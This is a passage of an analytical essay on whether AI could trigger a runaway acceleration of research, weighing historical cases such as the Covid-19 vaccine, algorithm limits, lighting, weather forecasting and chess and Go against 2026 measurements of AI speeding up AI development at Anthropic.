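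### A sudden surge: the Covid-19 vaccine

The fastest new vaccine developed before 2020, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years, and ten years was more typical. The American company Moderna, working with the US National Institutes of Health, developed a Covid-19 vaccine in less than a year.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January | 0 |
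| Researchers settle the vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 |
| The first volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| The final trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| US regulators authorise the vaccine | 18 December | 342 |

This was more than four times as fast as the mumps vaccine and more than ten times as fast as usual. Extra thinking during the emergency explains very little of the difference. The design took two days, so if a superhuman designer had produced the same vaccine instantly, it would have arrived two days sooner. The design was that quick because researchers had done most of the thinking earlier. They had learned how to hold the crucial protein in the right shape by working on MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, and other scientists had spent decades learning how to use mRNA, the genetic instructions in the vaccine.

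Most of the time saved came from doing several stages at once. A company normally waits for the results of one stage before it pays for the next. In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion to vaccines, partly for doses that would have been worthless if the trials had failed. Factories could therefore start production while the trials were still running.

The spread of the virus also helped produce results quickly. Moderna's final trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and within four months 196 of them had fallen ill with Covid-19, 185 who had received a placebo and 11 who had received the vaccine. A trial of the same size for a rare disease could have taken years to produce such a clear result.

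Some waiting remained because volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and US regulators wanted at least half of them to have had two months of follow-up after the second. Under those rules, neither money nor intelligence could have shortened the final trial to less than about three months. Researchers could already design the vaccine, so this limit on pace did not come from a lack of ability.

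The Covid-19 vaccine programme is good evidence that a field with a promising idea can move several times faster if someone pays for steps that may turn out to be useless. A surge of effort may achieve much less where people lack the crucial idea. By 2020, well-funded researchers had been looking for an HIV vaccine for more than 35 years without finding one. An AI company could copy the Covid-19 programme by starting large training runs before it has the results of smaller experiments, but if chips are scarce, it can't waste many on runs that turn out to be useless. We can't estimate r from the programme, because nobody knows how much research effort rose or how to measure the level of vaccine technology before and after.

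### Algorithms that have reached their limit

In some parts of computer science, people can prove that no further progress is possible. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if, in the worst case, the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as the problem gets larger.

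Nearly half the families of algorithms hardly improved after their first algorithm, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because someone found a way to avoid checking every possible answer. The median family improved by 15 per cent a year on problems with a million items and 28 per cent on problems with a billion. A typical family had only one or two improvements in its history, some of them enormous, whereas chips improved smoothly.

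Progress on algorithms has slowed. About a third of the known algorithm families improved during the 1970s, but only 7 per cent did in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson suggested that researchers had used up the easy ideas, had turned to approximate methods, or had found the best possible algorithms. To test the last explanation, Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, looked up the minimum number of steps that mathematicians have proved any algorithm needs for each problem. In 64 per cent of the families, the best known algorithm had reached that minimum, and in another 15 per cent it was close.

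Sorting is a problem where little room for improvement remains. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair would take about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945, sorts small groups and then combines them, and needs at most about 19 million. Because each comparison has only two possible results and a million items can be ordered in so many ways, no method that compares two items at a time can guarantee success with fewer than about 18.5 million. A future designer, however intelligent, could therefore reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by less than 3 per cent.

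In sorting and many similar problems, people reached the limit without help from AI. This is the clearest example of what sceptics expect to happen elsewhere. But "optimal" here ignores constant factors, so a programmer may still be able to make an optimal algorithm several times faster. About 15 per cent of the limits also depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved at the time.

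Even an optimal algorithm can be slow. In 22 of the families, including the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Liu counts these as optimal because researchers don't expect any exact method to do fundamentally better. A delivery company can avoid this problem by accepting a very good route instead of the best one. Liu's survey leaves out approximate methods like this, as well as algorithms for parallel and quantum computers, all of which can still improve.

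A lack of progress doesn't prove that a field has reached its limit. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that memory use had never improved, by their measure, in nearly 80 per cent of 118 algorithm families. The first algorithm in a family may often have been the best possible, but researchers may also have paid little attention to memory, since only 14 per cent of the papers in the study analysed it.

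Experts can also be wrong about where the limit is. In 1985 the computer scientist Andrew Yao conjectured a limit on how quickly a certain class of methods could add an item to a nearly full hash table, a common way to store data. If the table was 99 per cent full, these methods would need about 100 attempts in the worst case. The conjecture stood for 40 years until, as Chugh recounts, three researchers found a method in that class that beats the limit. The best method for a related problem, keeping a growing collection of books in order on a shelf, improved little for four decades. Researchers then improved it twice in quick succession and came "exceedingly close to the theoretical limit", according to Quanta Magazine's *New Book Sorting Algorithm Almost Reaches Perfection* (2025).

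These results also weaken one published estimate of r. Eth and Davidson's figure of about 4 for algorithms in general uses Sherry and Thompson's 28 per cent a year, an average over many decades. That average includes the rapid progress of the 1970s, so returns in the 2010s were probably much lower, at least for exact algorithms.

Growth in computing power may also have contributed to that progress. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but that researchers can't explore most of them until computers get faster. That would support Chan and colleagues' point that part of the measured return to research may really be a return to computing power.

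AI research differs from sorting because nobody has an exact mathematical definition of a good answer to an ordinary question. Without that definition, nobody can prove the minimum number of steps a language model needs to produce a good answer.

### The limits of lighting

Physics limits how much light a lamp can produce from a given amount of energy. One watt of pure green light, the colour our eyes are most sensitive to, gives 683 lumens. White light has to include colours we see less well, so its limit is lower, very roughly 350 lumens per watt if colours are to look natural. The economist William Nordhaus compiled most of the historical figures in the table.

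| Light source | Lumens per watt | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tallow candle, 1800 | 0.08 | 0.02% |
| Edison's carbon-filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 0.7% |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | 11.8 | 3% |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1980 | 12 | 3% |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 | 20% |
| Best LED bulbs of the early 2020s | About 210 | 60% |

People doubled the efficiency of lighting more than 11 times between the candle and the LED, and less than one more doubling is possible. A far more intelligent designer could therefore add very little to the efficiency of a good bulb, though it might make bulbs cheaper.

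Ordinary filament bulbs barely improved between 1920 and 1980, when they were still at 3 per cent of the physical limit. A hotter filament gives more light per watt but burns out sooner, and engineers had already found a good compromise. The stall was confined to this type of lamp, just as some ceilings on Ord's list apply only to one type of chip or algorithm. An observer in 1980 who had looked only at filament bulbs might have wrongly concluded that lighting as a whole was near its ceiling.

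Getting past such a ceiling can take a long time. Engineers had a visible red LED in 1962, but white LED light needs a bright blue one, which took another three decades. More work on filaments wouldn't have helped, because the people working on blue LEDs had to learn how to make good crystals of a material most of their colleagues had given up on.

### Weather forecasts and their horizon

Weather forecasters know roughly how far ahead they could predict the weather, but they haven't reached that limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual figure of two weeks to 1966, when researchers found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later simulations suggest a limit of about 15 to 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

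For decades, weather forecasts have improved by about a day per decade, so a five-day forecast today is roughly as accurate as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) still finds large improvements. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports the biggest rise in forecast skill in more than a decade, after an upgrade in late 2024. ECMWF says the upgrade cut the number of large errors in temperature and wind forecasts by about 10 per cent across much of the northern hemisphere. The centre also began running an AI forecasting system in February 2025.

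Good weather forecasts are now useful up to nine or ten days ahead. If the limit of predictability is 15 days, forecasters would take about five more decades to reach it at the past pace of about one day per decade. AI could help them reach that limit sooner without extending it.

Both weather forecasts and the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted are far beyond what people can do without computers. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and the result was badly wrong. Weather forecasting therefore doesn't fit the idea that a limit must lie near human ability, or the idea that a distant limit allows an explosion.

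AI has also made it less certain how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to see how long a forecast could last with a better description of the weather on the first day. They compared the model's forecast with what happened and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. After many rounds, the average error at ten days was 86 per cent smaller, and the forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days.

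Nobody could have made those forecasts in advance, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent. Many of the adjustments had evidently made up for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the measurements.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The AI weather models they tested mostly lack the butterfly effect, the rapid spread of tiny disturbances to larger patterns, because they learn from data that leaves out small and fast changes. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere than the version that uses one-day steps, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3.

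Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI models learn how small-scale weather affects large patterns on average, without picking up the fastest-growing errors. A model that leaves out detail can therefore forecast the large patterns better. They want researchers to revisit the theory of how far ahead weather is predictable. A better method might extend useful forecasts of large weather patterns, even if no one can predict two weeks ahead what hour a thunderstorm will start.

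### Chess and Go programs after they passed people

Games offer the most direct test of whether progress slows just above human ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won nine games and drew one at a tournament in Buenos Aires. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, yet its performance rating of 2,898 was higher than any rating a person had achieved by then. In 12 years, programmers had cut the search needed to play at this level by a factor of about 10,000.

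Programs have kept improving since then. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014, while the best programs are rated around 3,600. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because programs mostly play each other. Taken at face value, the gap means a top program would be favored by more than 50 to 1 against Carlsen at his peak.

Go programs improved even faster. The table gives DeepMind's own ratings for successive versions of AlphaGo.

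| Version | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | Beat the European champion 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo gained about 600 Elo points in the five months before it beat Lee and about 1,100 in the ten months after, so its progress hardly slowed as it passed the best human players. Elo ratings can exaggerate or hide such trends, as the earlier chess examples showed, but handicap games also suggest a substantial gap between programs and the best human players. In 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a two-stone head start and still won.

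Human Go players had not reached their own limit before AlphaGo. A study of 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 found that their decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, partly because they tried more new moves. Their play had changed comparatively little for decades before that, which an observer could easily have mistaken for a ceiling.

Some games have a ceiling near the best human player. Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player, lost only seven games in 45 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect opponent couldn't have beaten Tinsley unless he made a mistake, and he very rarely did. Chess may have a similar ceiling on results. The best programs draw so many games from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments choose unbalanced openings to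 reduce draws.

A system can also be far above human ability on average and still make mistakes that a person wouldn't. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program with a strategy that another program had discovered. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones without the program detecting it.

Superhuman chess and Go programs make it implausible that returns to intelligence generally stop at the human level, but the two games are unusually favourable cases. Their rules are fixed, and a program can play millions of games against itself, with the result known as soon as each one ends. Research rarely offers such quick and certain feedback. Improving chess programs also took increasing human effort, with an estimated r of only 0.8.

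### The researchers stayed human

In all these fields, people did the research. Their tools improved enormously, but success didn't make the researchers themselves much more capable.

The chip industry came closer to a feedback loop, because engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. Their computers became millions of times more powerful between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at about 35 per cent a year while the industry's research effort rose 18-fold. Better tools evidently aren't enough to start an explosion when people still have to do many of the tasks. Tadepalli's model predicts the same for machines that get faster without taking over the remaining work, so we can't infer from the history of chips what would happen if AI took over all of it.

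AlphaGo Zero improved itself in a more literal sense, by learning Go entirely from games against itself. Each improvement gave it stronger games to learn from. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for about 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master. But people had written its learning method, which stayed the same throughout, so AlphaGo Zero got better at Go without getting better at inventing ways to learn it. An AI system that does AI research could get better both at its task and at inventing ways to learn.

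## What AI has done to the pace of research so far

By 2026, AI systems were doing some of the research that produces their successors. Several groups have tried to measure how much this has sped up research.

### What each view predicts

If AI agents can find only the easier ideas, as in the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a jump, and progress then returns to the pace people set. If agents can find every idea people can but must wait for training runs or reach the limit on parallel work, the pace rises and then levels off. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, the pace keeps rising.

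Suppose a field used to gain 10 points a year on some index of progress, and it gains 20 in the first year after researchers start using AI.

| | Total gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump of 10 points, then the old pace | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| A pace that doubles once | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A pace that doubles every year | 20 | 60 | 140 |

After one year the three patterns give the same total, and after three they are far apart.

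Research could return to its old pace even if the agents hadn't run out of ideas they could find. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten and then stops improving. In Jones's equation, the field speeds up at first but also uses up ideas faster, so growth gradually falls back to its old rate. The pace stays high only if AI keeps adding labour. To tell whether a slowdown came from AI no longer improving or from agents running out of ideas they could find, we would need to know whether the AI was still improving when the pace fell.

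### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence from inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for "well-specified tasks", and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

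Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, to make the estimate, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'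 are. The benchmarks are also getting too easy for the best models, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

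Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful for comparing the three predictions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against an early levelling off, but outsiders can't check the finding.

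Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so the announcement adds little to METR's measurement.

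### A jump or a faster pace?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest type of model, could explain the public models' scores without any other change in pace. But METR also saw scores for unreleased models, and these kept rising quickly. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to 1.9.

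A jump and a faster pace could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. In that case, less of the acceleration would carry over to future models, but progress would still be faster than it was before Mythos.

A more serious challenge is that the same thing had happened before, when AI did much less research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled about a year later. If AI's help with research had added a second doubling to the first, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did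 originally. Instead, each company seems to have had one doubling, at different times.

Epoch AI had also linked faster progress to reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. So a single new training method can raise the pace for a long time without AI doing much of the research. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 fits this explanation. The disagreement is about why progress was still so fast in 2026, and most of the evidence on that is secret.

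### How much extra research effort this takes

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably much more than doubled research labour. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If growth in training compute used to supply half the progress and that growth hasn't changed, methods must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If it supplied a third, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

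Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace with no extra experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in METR's estimate and gets a range of about 4 to 9. But the company has been using up ideas faster for several months, so the figure today might be about 10. Anthropic employees informally reported about 12.

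The estimate that it takes ten times the labour to double the pace of research already assumes strong diminishing returns. Such a poor return is much what sceptics would expect, but it isn't independent evidence that returns diminish strongly. Employees' impressions of their own productivity are also weak evidence.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, useful work could have grown much less than the amount of code.

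Computing power may explain more of the speed-up than METR's figure of 80 per cent implies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Quadrupling both inputs makes progress four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. Allowing for the added computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about computing power doesn't answer this objection, because it concerned training, not experiments.

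AI might still be the indirect cause, since it made the extra experiments worthwhile. But a software intelligence explosion can't rely on buying more chips, so the acceleration that came from extra chips doesn't count toward one.

### Getting results with fewer experiments

If chips are scarce, AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal*, a benchmark that Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, measures this skill separately from coding. A person or AI model decides which experiments to run on each of eight AI research tasks. The same coding agent then runs the experiments for every participant and reports the results. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

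Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

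By this measure, models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing power they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

This is almost the reverse of the idea that AI will take research further without making it faster. The models are reaching a given result sooner at an accelerating rate, while the best result they can reach within the budget is improving at a steady rate. Part of the difference may arise because a small gain in quality looks like a large gain in efficiency when extra experiments add little. For example, if doubling the computing power late in a run improves the score by 5 per cent, a model that finishes 10 per cent ahead of an expert could have matched the expert with about a quarter of the computing power it used.

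The tasks are weak evidence about whether the models can find deeper ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the solutions that other models submitted, and found none with a component new to the literature. But the experts' solutions had none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an original idea to improve a solution, even for someone capable of one.

The tasks also come with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts could see their scores, so the second comparison is unfair to the model, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

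Models seem to be worse at another skill, choosing which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimated agreement between people was 77 per cent. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

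This matters for forecasts that treat judgement as one skill. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the share of simulations in which better judgement alone sustained acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that models improve as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments.

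They also applied their result to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which had found that AI's gains were too small to sustain acceleration. When they added the gain in judgement, acceleration sustained itself across most of the plausible range, provided AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

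### More work and more results

Anthropic's own measurements suggest that people still direct most of its research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement would affect the estimate.

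METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* uses a rule for estimating how much AI speeds up research from the share of the work it does. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. That is well below METR's estimate of 2. If 2 is right, AI must also be helping people with the work they lead, or something else must be adding to the speed-up.

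Real research tasks also seem harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates from different settings of how long a task AI can complete with 80 per cent success. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times those Google found. A company's models could therefore improve quickly on METR's well-specified tasks while its researchers notice a much smaller change.

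In ordinary software development, most of the extra activity from AI does not become finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose coding takes 36 per cent of the time needed to release a program, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing and talking to customers. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, releases rise by 30 per cent. Even if coding took no time, they would rise by only 56 per cent.

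If research at Anthropic responded to extra code in the same way, eight times as much code would make the research about 1.5 times as fast. That is below METR's central estimate of 1.9 and near the bottom of its 95 per cent interval, though the comparison is very rough. A company can also choose to improve each release instead of releasing more often, and AI researchers need fewer customers before they can use what they build.

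### Mathematics as a test of reach

Mathematics can test whether AI finds ideas that people could not find alone, because its problems stay the same for decades and a computer can check the answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

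Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP and VNP are classes of algebraic formulas. Whether they differ had been an open question since the late 1970s, and it is a counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a quantity called the permanent of a matrix isn't bounded by any polynomial in the matrix's size.

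These results make it very hard to maintain that AI can solve only the easier problems. The best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and an AI system can do together, which may be more than either could do alone.

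However, two great proofs within a week don't establish a new pace. People have been collecting unsolved problems for centuries, so a system that can suddenly solve harder ones has a backlog to work through. It could solve many in quick succession, followed by a quiet period until the next system arrives. That would be a very large one-time jump, but in its first few months it would look the same as a lasting speed-up.

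The search for elliptic curves of high rank has gone more slowly. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is (those whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions). Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

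Three steps in a few months is still fast, since the record had risen only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. But the gains came from extending an old method. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank, so if the search stalls at 32, mathematicians won't know whether they have reached a ceiling or need a better idea.

AI research could benefit less than mathematics from the same increase in reach, because a mathematician can check a finished proof on a computer, while an AI researcher still has to test even a brilliant idea in a large model.

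### Why these results don't settle it

The record is still very short. Kwa explains that his timelines model for METR probably can't be tested against earlier years because AI did so little of the research before 2025. METR's measurement of Anthropic covers only one year of faster progress. In the example at the start of this section, a pace that doubled once would give 10 points in each half of the first year, while one that doubled every year would give about 8.3 in the first half and 11.7 in the second. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody could reliably detect such a small difference.

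Companies also kept adding chips while AI took over more of the work, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Tadepalli's estimates of the returns have the same problem. Until a company's computing power stops growing, its history can't directly show what AI would do with a fixed stock of hardware.

A longer record would help with both problems, but it couldn't show how the process ends. Ord notes that a model of explosive growth can be accurate for a while and still be wrong about what happens later. The table compares two of the equations he discusses. In the first, the pace is proportional to A^1.1, where A is the level of progress. In the second, it is proportional to A log A, with the scale of A chosen so that the two equations give the same pace at the start and after a thousandfold improvement.

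| Improvement since the start | Growth rate if the pace follows A^1.1 | Growth rate if the pace follows A log A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 2 | 2 |
| 1 million-fold | 4 | 3 |

If the level at first triples every year, both equations take roughly four and a half years to reach the third row. About four and a half years after that, the level becomes infinite in the first equation, while in the second it always stays finite. Measurements as rough as today's couldn't distinguish 1.4 from 1.5 along the way, or detect a distant ceiling.

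Ord points out that a model of explosive growth could be accurate for only a short time and still describe a huge range of capabilities, because so much progress would happen in that time. Research can also speed up enormously without an explosion. Kwa's model rules out faster-than-exponential growth unless the inputs also grow that fast, yet it predicts that research output will reach 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

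### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents cut the training time by 1, 2 and 4 per cent in a week, adding agents still helps. If the cuts are 1, 2 and 2.1 per cent, about 100 agents can already do nearly all the work that can be done in parallel.

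Every group has to start from the same program. If one team grew over several months instead, its later members would face both harder ideas and more crowding, and the results wouldn't separate the two effects. Researchers could then give the agents better tools for sharing work and repeat the test. The increase in the useful size of a group, whether from 100 to 110 or from 100 to 1,000, would give some idea of how quickly the limit on parallel work can move.

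Ho and Whitfill called for experiments in 2025 because the historical data can't separate the effects of research labour and computing power. An experiment could give similar teams different amounts of each and compare their progress. The table shows the predictions for a team with ten times the labour and the same chips at different values of σ, which measures how well one input can replace the other. The predictions assume that the two inputs start out equally important.

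| σ | Rise in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 0 | None |

These predictions differ enough that even a fairly small experiment could rule some out. AI agents would make the experiment cheaper, since a laboratory can run ten times as many agents without hiring anyone. But copies of an agent tend to produce the same ideas, so the experiment should also vary how fast or how long each agent thinks. Otherwise a poor result could come from duplicated work rather than a shortage of chips.

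The size of the model being trained also matters. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ disagree because one assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. That assumption is probably right if extra agents help a lot with small models but less as models get larger. Testing this near the largest scale would take computing power that only a few companies have, and they may well keep the results confidential, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw.
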